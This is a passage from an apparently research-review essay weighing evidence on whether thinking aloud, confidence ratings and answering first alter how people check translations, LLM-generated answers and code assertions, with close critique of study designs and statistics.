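Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment and measured more outcomes than Jakobsen had. They analysed data from 13 graduate students of translation or interpreting in Beijing, who translated four English passages of about 150 words into Chinese. Two passages came from a fairly hard article about nostalgia and two from an easier one about cancer rates. The students first translated one passage from each article in silence. Two days later they translated the other two while thinking aloud, after practising with instructions modelled on Ericsson and Simon's. An eye tracker counted fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), and the students rated the difficulty of each passage afterwards. Two graders scored the translations.

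| Outcome | Silent session | Think-aloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 1,017 s | 1,308 s (+29%) |
| Final revision phase | – | About 65 s longer, not significant |
| Fixations on the English source | About 806 | About 1,151 (+43%) |
| Fixations on the Chinese translation | – | No detectable change |
| Rated difficulty (0–10), easy passages | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Rated difficulty (0–10), hard passages | 5.4 | 5.6 |
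| Quality, easy passages | – | Slightly lower |
| Quality, hard passages | – | No detectable change |

The final revision phase is the part of the task most like checking, because the student has a complete draft and is looking for things to fix. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, this phase lasted 65 seconds longer when students thought aloud. That is about a third longer than in silence, roughly the same slowdown as for the task as a whole. They report that the difference was not significant, and their standard error gives a 95% interval from about 12 seconds shorter to 143 seconds longer. The experiment was too small to show whether thinking aloud lengthens the final check.

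Fixations on the source rose by 43%, more than the time did, while the number of fixations on the translation hardly changed. The students may have been comparing the two texts more carefully, but they may also have read the English source aloud or rested their eyes on it while they talked. In a verification study, a researcher could easily take such a pattern for more careful comparison with the evidence, even though it could have these other causes. The fixation counts come from only 11 students, because the recordings of the other two contained very little gaze data.

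In interviews, almost all the students said they thought faster than they could speak. Some felt talking helped them check whether a sentence sounded natural and choose words more deliberately. Others said it dampened their ideas and frustrated them, and two noticed no effect on how they worked.

In all of these comparisons, everyone worked silently first, so any difference between silence and thinking aloud could also come from the order of the sessions. By the second session the students had practised the task, knew the equipment and had already met both topics, which should have made them faster. The slowdown is therefore probably real and may be an underestimate. The drop in quality is much harder to interpret. Practice should have raised quality, but students who were bored by the second session may have tried less hard, so the lower scores could come from thinking aloud, boredom or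 both.

A second problem is that each passage appeared in only one condition. Sun and colleagues matched the passages with a readability formula on which higher scores mean easier text. The two hard passages scored similarly, at 46.4 and 45.4, but the two easy ones scored 72 and 65.9, and the students translated the less readable of these while thinking aloud. Three other students had judged the pairs about equal, but that is a small sample. The apparent harm from thinking aloud was greatest on the easy passages, where it added an estimated 342 seconds, compared with 131 on the hard ones. Quality fell only on the easy passages.

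The estimate for the hard passages is also weakened because Sun and colleagues removed two sessions of more than 36 minutes each before the analysis. They link these sessions to the hard passage that students translated aloud. Removing them makes thinking aloud appear to add less time on hard text than it did for those students.

AI answers are often easy to read, so it would matter a good deal for checking them if thinking aloud did the most harm on easy text. This experiment only weakly supports that idea, because practice and differences between the passages could have affected the results. Having half the students start with the think-aloud session, and using each passage equally often in both conditions, would have largely cancelled out those effects.

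### Do revisers who explain more find more?

In *Should Revision Trainees Think Aloud while Revising Somebody Else's Translation?*, Robert and Brunette (2016) had sixteen professional revisers each correct French translations of four Dutch press releases of about 500 words. Master's students had written the translations, and the researchers adjusted them so that each contained about the same proportion of errors. A panel of nine translators and lecturers decided what counted as an error. Almost all the revisers worked at their usual workplace, with dictionaries and the internet, on a laptop that logged their keystrokes. They thought aloud during all four texts, so the study had no silent condition for comparison.

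On average, the revisers talked for 37% of the time. How much they talked did not reliably predict how many errors they detected, how many they corrected properly or how long they took. In an earlier analysis, Robert had concluded from this that thinking aloud did not seem to affect revision, but the analysis only compares people who talked a lot with people who talked less. If having to speak at all makes a reviser more careful, it did so for all 16, and comparing them with each other cannot show that effect. The sample is also small for testing whether the amount of talking matters. With 16 people, only a correlation of about .5 or more would have been significant in the usual two-sided test.

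The content of the revisers' remarks was more informative than the amount they said. Robert and Brunette distinguished remarks that only registered a problem, such as that a phrase sounds strange, from diagnoses that named it, such as that a sentence is too long or needs a capital letter. Revisers who diagnosed a larger share of the errors detected more of them (r = .43) and worked longer (r = .59). The pattern was similar for revisers who more often named a problem and, in the same remark, a solution or a way to look for one (r = .44 with detection and .57 with time).

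Robert and Brunette describe these correlations as effects of thinking aloud on revision, but the study design doesn't support that causal claim. A skilled reviser is likely to find more errors and also to have the vocabulary to explain them. A patient reviser will find more errors and have more time to explain them. In either case, diagnoses and detections would rise together even if thinking aloud had no effect. Separating these possibilities would require a control group that revised silently.

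The correlations are also uncertain. Four tables contain 51 of them, many overlapping, and about two or three would be significant by chance if there were no real relationships. Robert and Brunette used one-sided tests, and neither of the two correlations with detection would be significant in a two-sided test. The true value of the .43 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.1 to .76.

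Still, explaining an error could plausibly help people find the next one, since people improved so much at the Tower of Hanoi when they had to give reasons. Robert and Brunette propose testing this directly by asking trainee revisers to justify their changes aloud. That would be directed verbalization, so a benefit would be weak evidence about the effect of plain think-aloud.

### Counting doubts that people only mention

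Robert and Brunette counted an error as detected if the reviser corrected it properly, tried to correct it but got it wrong, or made what they call a simple detection. In a simple detection, the reviser voices a doubt, starts an edit or looks something up, but the final text shows no change. In their example, a text contains 20 errors and the reviser corrects ten properly, corrects two wrongly and makes three simple detections, which gives a detection score of 75%.

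Suppose that for two of those three simple detections, she said "hm, is that right?" and moved on without touching the keyboard. If she had revised the same text in silence and had the same doubts, she would have scored 13 out of 20, or 65%. Thinking aloud would seem to have raised detection by ten percentage points, when it had only let the researcher record two more doubts.

This did not affect the study's original comparison of ways of revising, because everyone thought aloud under all of them, but it would ruin a comparison with a silent control. It may also inflate the correlations between talk and detection, since a reviser who voices more doubts is credited with more simple detections. The study's other measure, revision quality, allows a rough check because it counts only proper corrections in the final text. Diagnoses correlated at .31 with quality and .43 with detection, and the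 combined remarks at .34 and .44. Lower correlations with quality are what we would expect if speech inflates the detection score, though with 16 people the difference could easily be chance. Inflation also cannot explain all of the results, because remarks that something merely sounded wrong correlated more strongly with quality (r = .61) than with detection (r = .46).

The detection score also does not account for false alarms. A reviser who voiced doubt about every phrase would score 100% without changing a word, so researchers who count voiced doubts also need to count those about correct passages.

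Speech is also an incomplete record of the revisers' reasoning. For about 36% of the errors they detected, they fixed the problem, or tried to, without ever saying what it was.

The same choice comes up when someone thinks aloud while checking an AI's answers. A participant might read an incorrect claim that a drug trial had 412 patients, mutter that this seems high, and then mark the answer correct. Robert and Brunette's rule would count the error as detected, even though her verdict shows that she relied on a wrong answer. It is useful to record both, because someone who notices an error and accepts it anyway needs different help from someone who never notices it. But people who work in silence give only a verdict, so a test of whether thinking aloud changes checking has to compare verdicts.

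### Newer machine text, and fewer voices

In more recent studies of post-editing, participants often don't speak during the task. Jia, Carl and Wang, in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, studied 30 first-year postgraduate students through keystroke logs, screen recordings and retrospective reports. In *QE4PE* (2025), twelve professional translators in each language direction corrected machine translations, with and without highlights on words that might be wrong, while the software logged their edits. Both studies can show what people changed and when, but not whether speaking would have altered their edits. Both also concern machine translation, so they are at best indirect evidence of how people correct answers or reports from a large language model.

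Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, used separate groups to measure effort and to collect think-aloud speech. Nineteen people post-edited two news articles while an eye tracker recorded them and they rated their effort. Nine others post-edited the same articles while thinking aloud. Vieira left the second group's eye movements out of the statistics because talking could have altered them. This design shows which sentences are hard when people are not thinking aloud, and what people think about when they reach them. In the larger project, Vieira found that the two kinds of evidence agreed to some extent, with more verbal activity on the sentences that had required more effort from the other group.

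Comparing the two groups cannot test reactivity, however, because the silent group saw and rated one sentence at a time, whereas the group that thought aloud had the whole text on screen. Vieira also had to exclude a tenth person, who found it difficult to think aloud. If many people drop out of a study for that reason, those who remain may differ from the silent group even before they start thinking aloud.

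The quality of the machine's text may matter even more than the method of recording. Nitzke reports that the final texts in Krings's study were on average only 36.9% similar to the machine output. The post-editors were rewriting most of what they received, so few of them were probably at risk of accepting a bad sentence because it read well. In a fluent AI answer, most sentences can stay, and the errors read like the rest of the text. People correcting rough text have to stop at nearly every sentence anyway, so thinking aloud can't make them stop much more often. With fluent text, thinking aloud might make someone pause over a sentence she would otherwise have skimmed, but she might also just read it aloud, find that it sounds fine and move on.

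## What do studies of people checking AI output show about thinking aloud?

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to think aloud or work in silence while checking AI output. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none on 6 December 2026. They did not cover PubMed, the wider web or the news, so they could have missed a study of, say, doctors checking an AI's diagnoses.

No study here directly tests whether thinking aloud changes how carefully people check AI output, but such an experiment looks feasible. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), researchers had 640 people think aloud while solving number puzzles, put another 60 in a control condition, and used software to check that people kept talking. A similar study could replace the puzzles with AI answers and randomly assign people to think aloud or work silently.

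So far, the evidence comes from studies in which every participant thought aloud. In a few cases, the same researchers also ran a study on similar material in which participants didn't think aloud. Comparing the two gives some clues about the effect of thinking aloud, but the studies always differ in other ways too.

### Similar questions, with and without thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues followed their sixteen think-aloud sessions with a preregistered online experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers, without thinking aloud. When sources were available, people opened at least one in 63.8% of cases in the think-aloud sessions, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues list this gap among their limitations as an example of how a think-aloud study might change what people do.

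| | Think-aloud sessions | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16, from social media and mailing lists | 308 US adults, from a paid research panel |
| Setting | Video call with a moderator, about an hour | Alone, about 15 minutes |
| Pay | $20 | $3.75 |
| Task | Three questions, each attempted twice, with live ChatGPT | Eight questions, each with one prepared answer |
| Wrong AI answers | 13 of 48 first responses (first attempt) | Half, by design |
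| Opened a source when available | 63.8% | 25.8% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 9 of 13 (first attempt) | 68% to 83%, depending on the format |
| Accepted correct answers | 33 of 34 (first attempt) | 67% to 80%, depending on the format |

Much of the gap in how often people opened sources could have arisen even if thinking aloud had no effect. ChatGPT rarely gave sources unprompted at the time, and on the first attempt people had them for only 17 tasks. Before the second attempt, the moderator showed everyone a list of follow-up prompts, including one that asked for "supporting sources", and sources then appeared for 30 tasks. Over both attempts, people opened sources in 30 of these 47 cases (63.8%). Many of them had therefore asked for the links they opened. In the online experiment, half of the answers came with three links, whether or not people wanted them.

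The moderator's questions may also have encouraged checking. The instruction was simply to try to say everything that came to mind. But when people fell silent, the moderator asked for their answer, their confidence and "What would help you gain more confidence in your answer?" For someone looking at an unsupported claim from ChatGPT, the obvious answer is that a source would help.

Pay and participants also differed. Hourly rates were not far apart, at about $20 and $15, but people online could earn more per hour by clicking through faster, while those on a scheduled call had less reason to hurry. Half of the think-aloud participants counted as highly knowledgeable about language models, whereas online participants on average called themselves moderately familiar with them.

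There is little sign that people accepted fewer wrong answers in the sessions, as they should have if the sessions made them more careful. On the first attempt, their final answers agreed with ChatGPT in 9 of the 13 cases (69%) where its first response was wrong, which is within the range from the online experiment. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 39% to 91%, so a large benefit is still possible. On the second attempt, people had sources for nearly twice as many tasks but changed only 3 of 47 answers, perhaps partly because they had already committed to an answer.

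People in the think-aloud sessions may have made better use of the sources they opened. Over both attempts, they opened a source in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and rejected the wrong answer in 7. In the online experiment, people who opened a source rejected the wrong answer 37% of the time. But the questions alone could explain the difference. Kim and colleagues had chosen the online questions because fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer them, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the correct ones.

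People can also open many sources without thinking aloud. In the online experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The documents were in the same window as the AI's verdict, and the task was explicitly fact-checking. The interface and the task may therefore affect how often people open sources as much as a think-aloud session does.

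Warren and colleagues first tested their task on five people who thought aloud. The first three read the evidence so closely that they largely ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit for each claim. The last two people paid more attention to the AI. Thinking aloud was probably not the main cause of the close reading, because most people in the later experiment also opened all the evidence, even with the new question and the time limit.

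### Ten programmers who caught more errors

A second comparison gives more reason to suspect that thinking aloud improves checking. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that an AI had written. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, here about a function's result. In one example, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and the AI's assertion wrongly ignores pairs of equal numbers. In an online survey, the programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way.

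Ten other programmers then thought aloud while judging assertions for five of the same functions. They got 39 of 50 judgements right (78%). Survey respondents' accuracy on those functions would be about 56% if weighted to the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions.

The published counts also show roughly how the think-aloud group did better. Its members saw 30 incorrect assertions and 20 correct ones. They called 29 of the 50 incorrect and made 11 mistakes in all. If every judgement was either "correct" or "incorrect", they must have identified 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions and wrongly called 5 of the 20 correct ones incorrect.

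| | Detection | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, same five functions | 49% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Thinking aloud | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |

By this estimate, the programmers who thought aloud were not simply more suspicious. They were much better at telling wrong assertions from correct ones.

Thinking aloud still can't be credited with the whole difference, because the programmers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Every assertion in the think-aloud study came with an accurate comment, while in the survey some comments were accurate, some were inaccurate and some were missing. The think-aloud group also judged five assertions instead of ten, so they had less time to get tired. Each assertion's survey rate comes from only about 14 answers, and the researchers picked these five functions because the gap between their two rates was unusually large or small, so some of the rates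 would probably be less extreme in a repeat survey.

Even so, the 22-point gap is large, and it may plausibly have arisen because thinking aloud discouraged quick judgements. Programmers in the survey took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one, so they may have missed many errors by relying on a quick impression. In the think-aloud study, only 3 of the 50 judgements rested entirely on intuition. Someone talking to a researcher may find it awkward to say "looks fine" and move on, much as the students in Russo and colleagues' experiment may have found it harder to skip the multiplication. The survey did not record how people reached their judgements, so this explanation is a guess.

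Kaufman and colleagues used the think-aloud sessions to understand why people in the survey had missed so many errors. But if people check more thoroughly when they think aloud, their reasoning doesn't reliably show why people working in silence make mistakes.

### Instructions that ask people to check

Several studies of people working with AI describe their method as thinking aloud but also ask for reasons or opinions. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students used ChatGPT to help them write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as intended. The researchers asked them to say what they were doing and why, and gave them questions to help them talk, such as "What do you think of the generated answer?" That question is close to an instruction to check the answer, because a student who would otherwise have pasted it straight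 into her code now needs an opinion about it, and she probably has to read it to form one.

Other researchers ask such questions only when people stop talking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists these questions for a fact-checking study, apparently the one by Warren and colleagues. They include "Why did you check [the evidence/explanation/AI certainty]?", a request to explain one's confidence, and a question about whether the AI's certainty score affected the decision. A person who is asked these questions about her first claim then knows what the researcher is interested in, and may check later claims differently.

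Asking these questions only when participants go quiet also means that researchers treat people in the same study differently. A quiet participant may have to justify many decisions, while a talkative one may never be asked. If the quiet participants then check more carefully, the questions could be the cause, or quiet people could be more careful to begin with. Researchers could avoid this problem by using only a neutral reminder, such as "please keep talking".

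Some researchers doubt that careful wording can solve the problem. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), people chatted with an AI and annotated their own thoughts. The researchers warn that people who know they must report their thoughts may adjust the conversation to make reporting easier, for example by stating stronger preferences than they hold. They call this reactivity unavoidable because any method that makes thoughts visible also makes people aware of being observed. But that awareness need not change behaviour by an amount that matters. In Fox, Ericsson and Best's meta-analysis, people knew that someone was recording their thoughts, and plain thinking aloud still made almost no difference to performance on average.

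### What 44 people noticed about thinking aloud

*The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026) analysed 44 university employees' own accounts of how thinking aloud affected them. Each had spent 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes about how gut bacteria affect physical and mental health. They were told to narrate their stream of consciousness, and a moderator in the room only reminded them to keep talking. Afterwards, they rated how far they agreed that thinking aloud had "greatly impacted" their approach and explained their rating in a few sentences.

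Choi and Arguello sorted the explanations into 21 kinds of influence, 7 negative and 14 positive. One answer could count under several. The most common were:

- It felt unfamiliar or unnatural (10 people).
- It divided their attention (8).
- It took extra time (7).
- It made them more aware of their own thinking (6).
- It made them check whether they understood what they were reading (5).
- It helped them focus, organize their thoughts, act more deliberately or remember what they read (5 each).

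Three people felt self-conscious. One of them took the research more seriously so as not to sound stupid, but was also distracted from reading by wondering whether it was time to talk again, and felt more committed to a path after saying it aloud. These effects could help or hinder someone checking an AI's answer. Self-consciousness might lead them to open another source, but distraction might make them miss a wrong number in it, and commitment might keep them from changing their mind.

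People also disagreed about how thinking aloud affected them. Three said it disrupted their focus, while five said it improved it. One said they went off on more tangents, while four said they stayed on track better. If these accounts are right, thinking aloud may help some people check and hinder others. Choi and Arguello examined working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, as a possible explanation. People with high capacity mentioned twice as many negative effects as people with low capacity (22 against 11), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .061).

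Eight of the 44 participants mentioned divided attention in a short written answer, but others may have experienced it and written about something else. Nobody searched in silence for comparison, and people who feel more focused are not necessarily working better. Participants were also learning from web pages, not judging AI answers. The five who checked their comprehension were asking themselves whether they understood a page, not whether it was true. The participants' answers are more useful as a list of effects to look for in a verification study than as evidence of how often those effects occur.

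### When the listener answers

Strict think-aloud depends on a listener who does not respond, but some new software does. *PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who work on architectural floor plans. It transcribes what users say, turns their remarks into notes pinned to the relevant part of the plan, and shows short AI suggestions beside the mouse pointer. Twelve professionals compared it with a simpler version that only displayed a live transcript. They felt that the full version helped them more in using their spoken thoughts and keeping track of their work.

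This comparison cannot show the effect of speaking, because people spoke with both versions. They were also inspecting and annotating designs, not looking for errors in AI output. But the tool illustrates a problem that could arise if researchers collected think-aloud data with software that responds to what people say. Suppose a woman reading an AI's summary says that 412 patients seems like a lot, and the software suggests that she look at the source. If she then finds that the number is wrong, the researcher can't tell whether she would have looked without the suggestion.

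When an AI replies to people thinking aloud, the reply can also change what they say next. Gmeiner and colleagues wanted speaking to be worth the user's effort, which is sensible for a product but gives people a reason to say whatever brings useful help. In *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025), one user who practised with an AI interviewer said it felt "more like a two-way communication" than practising alone. That helps people prepare for an interview, but it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know how someone checks AI output alone.

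People who chat with an AI sometimes think aloud in their messages without being asked. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied such messages in two board games, Connect Four (139 people) and Othello (111 people). Participants finished a game with an AI assistant and then played similar positions without it. The researchers counted a message as thinking aloud if it contained the player's own reasoning, such as a move they were considering and why.

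In Othello, people who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages did better in the later games (ρ = .36), and people who more often asked for a solution did worse (ρ = −.22). Thinking aloud was not detectably related to how well people played while the assistant was available. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.78 more discs (on a 64-square board) than a comparison group that never had the assistant.

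Li and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and at least three explanations fit them. Putting an idea into words may help people learn. Players who attend closely to the board may both have more to say and learn more. The comparison with the group that had no assistant does not show which of these is right, because it compares the most talkative players with a mixture of attentive and inattentive ones. More skilled players may also both talk more and perform better. The correlation held after the researchers adjusted for skill before the assistant became available, but their measures of skill barely predicted later performance even among people who played without AI.

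The third explanation is that the assistant taught some people more than others. It was less likely to give players who thought aloud the best move outright, and more likely to give them a question that directed them to part of the board. When Li and colleagues rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move and gave them to the assistant again, it was more likely to answer directly. This shows that the way people write can change the help they get, but not that the different help improved their later games.

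Even if thinking aloud did cause the better play, that would be little evidence about whether it helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers gave the assistant the best move in advance, so players had few errors to find, and the outcome was how well they played after the assistant was removed. Li and colleagues also re-sorted the messages using a scheme from other researchers, which included a category called critical evaluation that sounds closest to checking. The share of a player's messages in that category had no significant relationship with performance, with or without the assistant.

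## Do confidence ratings and required first answers change checking?

In many verification studies, people don't think aloud, but researchers still interrupt them with questions. Researchers may ask for a confidence rating after each item, or for the participant's own answer before showing the AI's. These questions take only a few seconds, but they too can change how people check. In some experiments, confidence ratings make people slower and more cautious. Designers require a first answer when they want people to rely less on AI, so researchers who require one to measure reliance may also be reducing it.

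### What the extra questions are for

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common design that psychologists call a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge and the AI as advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see an AI's prediction with an explanation, make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

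Confidence ratings can suggest how to help people who miss errors. Someone who accepts a wrong answer with low confidence might only need a reminder to look again, but a reminder would do little for someone who is certain. The first answer, given before people see the AI's, shows what difference the AI made. It helps distinguish people who adopted the AI's wrong answer from those who had already made the same mistake on their own.

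When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a drug trial had 100 patients, the AI's answer is 140, and she settles on 120. Her weight of advice, which can't be calculated without her first answer, is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the AI's answer. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

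Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used the measure in an experiment where students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, before and after receiving advice. They point out that it can't be calculated when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes produce odd values, so someone who moves from 138 to 144 after advice of 140 scores 3. They therefore also analysed separately whether people changed their answers and by how much. When the advice was further from their first answer, people were more likely to change it, but they gave the advice less weight.

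For yes-or-no answers, researchers can count how often people switch after disagreeing with the AI, which also requires a first answer.

### Ratings can make people more cautious

*Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 28 people each. In the first, people saw 400 rectangles, each divided by a jagged line, and judged whether orange or blue covered more area. For half of the rectangles, they then rated their confidence by pressing a key from 1 to 4. For the other half, they pressed whichever of those keys the computer highlighted, so both conditions involved an extra keypress. People were right 82% of the time with ratings and 79% without, and median decision time was 1.74 seconds with ratings and 1.52 without. In the second experiment, people judged which of two circles contained more dots. Ratings raised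 accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and median decision time from 0.94 to 1.06 seconds.

Double and Birney (2024) point out in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* that a rating given after a decision can't affect that decision. The effect must come from having rated earlier decisions and expecting to rate this one. It may also outlast the ratings. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonder and Gopher (2019) in which the gain in accuracy carried over to a later task without ratings. If the same people work with and without ratings, comparing the two conditions may therefore understate the effect.

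Ratings could slow people down because they divide their attention between the decision and the coming rating, or because they become more cautious. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a noisy build-up of evidence. The evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person decides when it reaches either of them. The model has three main quantities:

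- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. Divided attention should lower it.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries. More cautious people set them further apart, so they need more evidence before they decide.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the picture and pressing the key. Divided attention could lengthen it.

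With the noise set to 1, the standard formulas are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

| Invented example | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Accuracy | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 1 | 1.4 | 80% | 0.42 s |
| Ratings make people more cautious | 1 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.53 s |
| Ratings divide their attention | 0.8 | 1.4 | 75% | 0.44 s |

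Caution and divided attention both slow people down, but caution raises accuracy and divided attention lowers it. A longer non-decision time would also slow them down but leave accuracy the same. When Li and colleagues fitted the model to their data, the boundaries were further apart in both experiments when people gave confidence ratings. They detected no change in drift rate or non-decision time. People seem to have waited for more evidence before answering, probably because the ratings kept reminding them that they might be wrong.

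Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, repeated the rectangle task with 94 patients with depression and 97 healthy people, all aged 14 to 25. Ratings made both groups slower and more cautious. Healthy people's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.9%, but the patients' rose by only about one percentage point, not a reliable change. More caution therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. Only one of the study's two analyses of drift rates showed an increase with ratings in the healthy group, so it is unclear whether ratings also improve the evidence that people gather.

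If the same thing happens when people check AI output, confidence ratings would make them take longer over each answer and catch somewhat more errors. But the rectangle task showed all the evidence on the screen, whereas a person checking an AI's answer may have to open a source to find any evidence that it is wrong. If she only rereads a fluent sentence that contains a wrong number, her drift rate may be close to zero. With a drift rate of exactly zero, the model predicts 50% accuracy wherever the boundaries are, so extra caution would only slow her down. The gain would depend on whether caution leads her to open the source, and the rectangle task had no equivalent choice.

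Li and colleagues also fixed the starting point midway between the boundaries and analysed responses only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether ratings push people towards one of the two answers. In a verification study, such a push could make people call more AI answers wrong, including correct ones.

### When ratings do nothing or do harm

Other experiments have found different effects on accuracy. Li and colleagues cite two studies by Baranski and Petrusic in which ratings slowed people down but did not reliably change their accuracy. Double and Birney found that ratings can lower accuracy if people give them at the same time as the decision. In their 2024 experiments, two squares of dots flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and people chose the one with more dots. Sometimes the options were "left" and "right", and sometimes they were "definitely left", "maybe left",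 "maybe right" and "definitely right".

In the experiment that compared both kinds of rating, people were right 79.2% of the time without ratings, 79.8% when they rated their confidence after deciding, and 71.3% when one click gave both the decision and the confidence. Rating confidence afterward did not slow them down. In another experiment, the combined choice did no detectable harm when the buttons appeared after a 4.5-second wait. That suggests the problem was having to decide and rate at once, not the number of buttons.

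The later ratings helped in Li's experiments but not in these, possibly because Li's pictures stayed on screen until people answered. Here the dots vanished after a sixth of a second, so a more cautious person had nothing left to look at. AI answers usually stay on screen, like Li's pictures. Researchers who use a combined scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely wrong" still have some reason to separate the verdict from the rating, though combining them may do less harm when people have plenty of time.

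Ratings may also help some people and hurt others. In their earlier review, Double and Birney describe their own experiment, in which older adults solved the visual puzzles in Raven's matrices. Rating their confidence improved the scores of people who had been confident in their reasoning beforehand and lowered the scores of people who had not. This held after the researchers adjusted for reasoning ability.

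The word "confident" may be partly responsible. In Double and Birney (2019), *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, people solved 12 of the puzzles and answered a question after each. One group rated how confident they were in their answer, another rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and a control group rated how closely the squares matched. The groups' average scores were almost the same (7.06, 7.18 and 6.88). But among people who had predicted high scores, both groups asked how "confident" they were did better than the control group. In a second experiment, confidence ratings mainly lowered the scores of people who had predicted low scores. Double and Birney did not detect this pattern when they asked how "likely" the answer was to be correct.

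Replacing "confident" with "likely" is easy, but the evidence that it solves the problem is weak. The results for the two wordings did not differ reliably, and most of the key differences were only just significant. Double and Birney also excluded 64 of the 287 people they recruited because they had solved two puzzles or fewer. If ratings lower some people's scores, this rule could have removed some of the people whose scores fell most.

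If confident and unconfident checkers react to ratings in opposite ways, the effects could cancel out in the average, as can happen with thinking aloud. Ratings might also exaggerate the difference between experts and novices, since experts are usually more confident. Both possibilities are speculative, because people's confidence in solving puzzles may have little to do with their confidence in spotting an AI's mistakes. Factual questions are closer than puzzles to much of what people check, and Double and Birney's review describes a study by Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) in which ratings had no effect on answers to general-knowledge questions. However, that finding comes from comparing separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would give.

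### Rating an answer before revising it

In the judge-advisor design, people often rate their first answer right before they can change it. *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* tested this sequence without any advice. In three experiments, people gave a first and a final answer to the same visual question. In between, they rated their confidence, did another small task or looked at a blank screen. When they rated their first answer after giving it, their final answers improved less than when they looked at a blank screen. They also changed their minds less often, and their changes were less likely to correct an error.

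Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025) report the same pattern for perceptual and memory tasks in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*. In *No Evidence of Metacognitive Assessment Improving Metacognitive Regulation or Task Performance* (2026), they studied word recognition, including whether people used hints, and found no convincing evidence that ratings affected performance either way.

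These findings don't necessarily contradict Li's. Someone who has considered her first answer more carefully, or has just said how sure she is, may be less willing to change it. In a study with AI advice, this would lower the weight of advice. People would adopt fewer wrong answers from the AI but also fewer correct ones, and researchers might conclude that people rely on AI less than they really do. But advice gives people a much better reason to change their minds than a second look at the same picture, so the effect could be smaller or absent. Researchers could test this by asking only half the participants to rate their first answers.

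### Answering before the AI does

People who see the AI's answer first may use it as the starting point for their own thinking. Researchers can test this by varying when the answer appears, as in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment that required a first answer, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the photographs, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, after which they could change their answer. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

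Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of advice, and higher than without AI. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Participants kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed with it, and kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.

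But these percentages cover only the pairs on which people had already disagreed with the AI, so it isn't fair to compare them with cases in which everyone saw the advice. The published figures also allow a comparison across all pairs:

| | Verdict shown at once | Own answer first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person ended up with its answer | 28% | 38% |
| AI right: person ended up with the other answer | 6.0% | 4.3% |
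| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

By this comparison, people who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often and rejected its correct answers less often. Kokje and colleagues also report significantly worse performance on the AI's errors when people answered first. They still describe overreliance as lower because they count only wrong advice that people saw and accepted, which fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all pairs. In another 1.9% of pairs, people made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so they saw no advice and did not check again.

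The right count depends on the study's purpose. The narrower count better shows how persuasive wrong advice is, but the broader count is better when only the final decision matters. If a border guard lets the wrong man through, the result is the same whether the AI persuaded the guard or failed to correct him.

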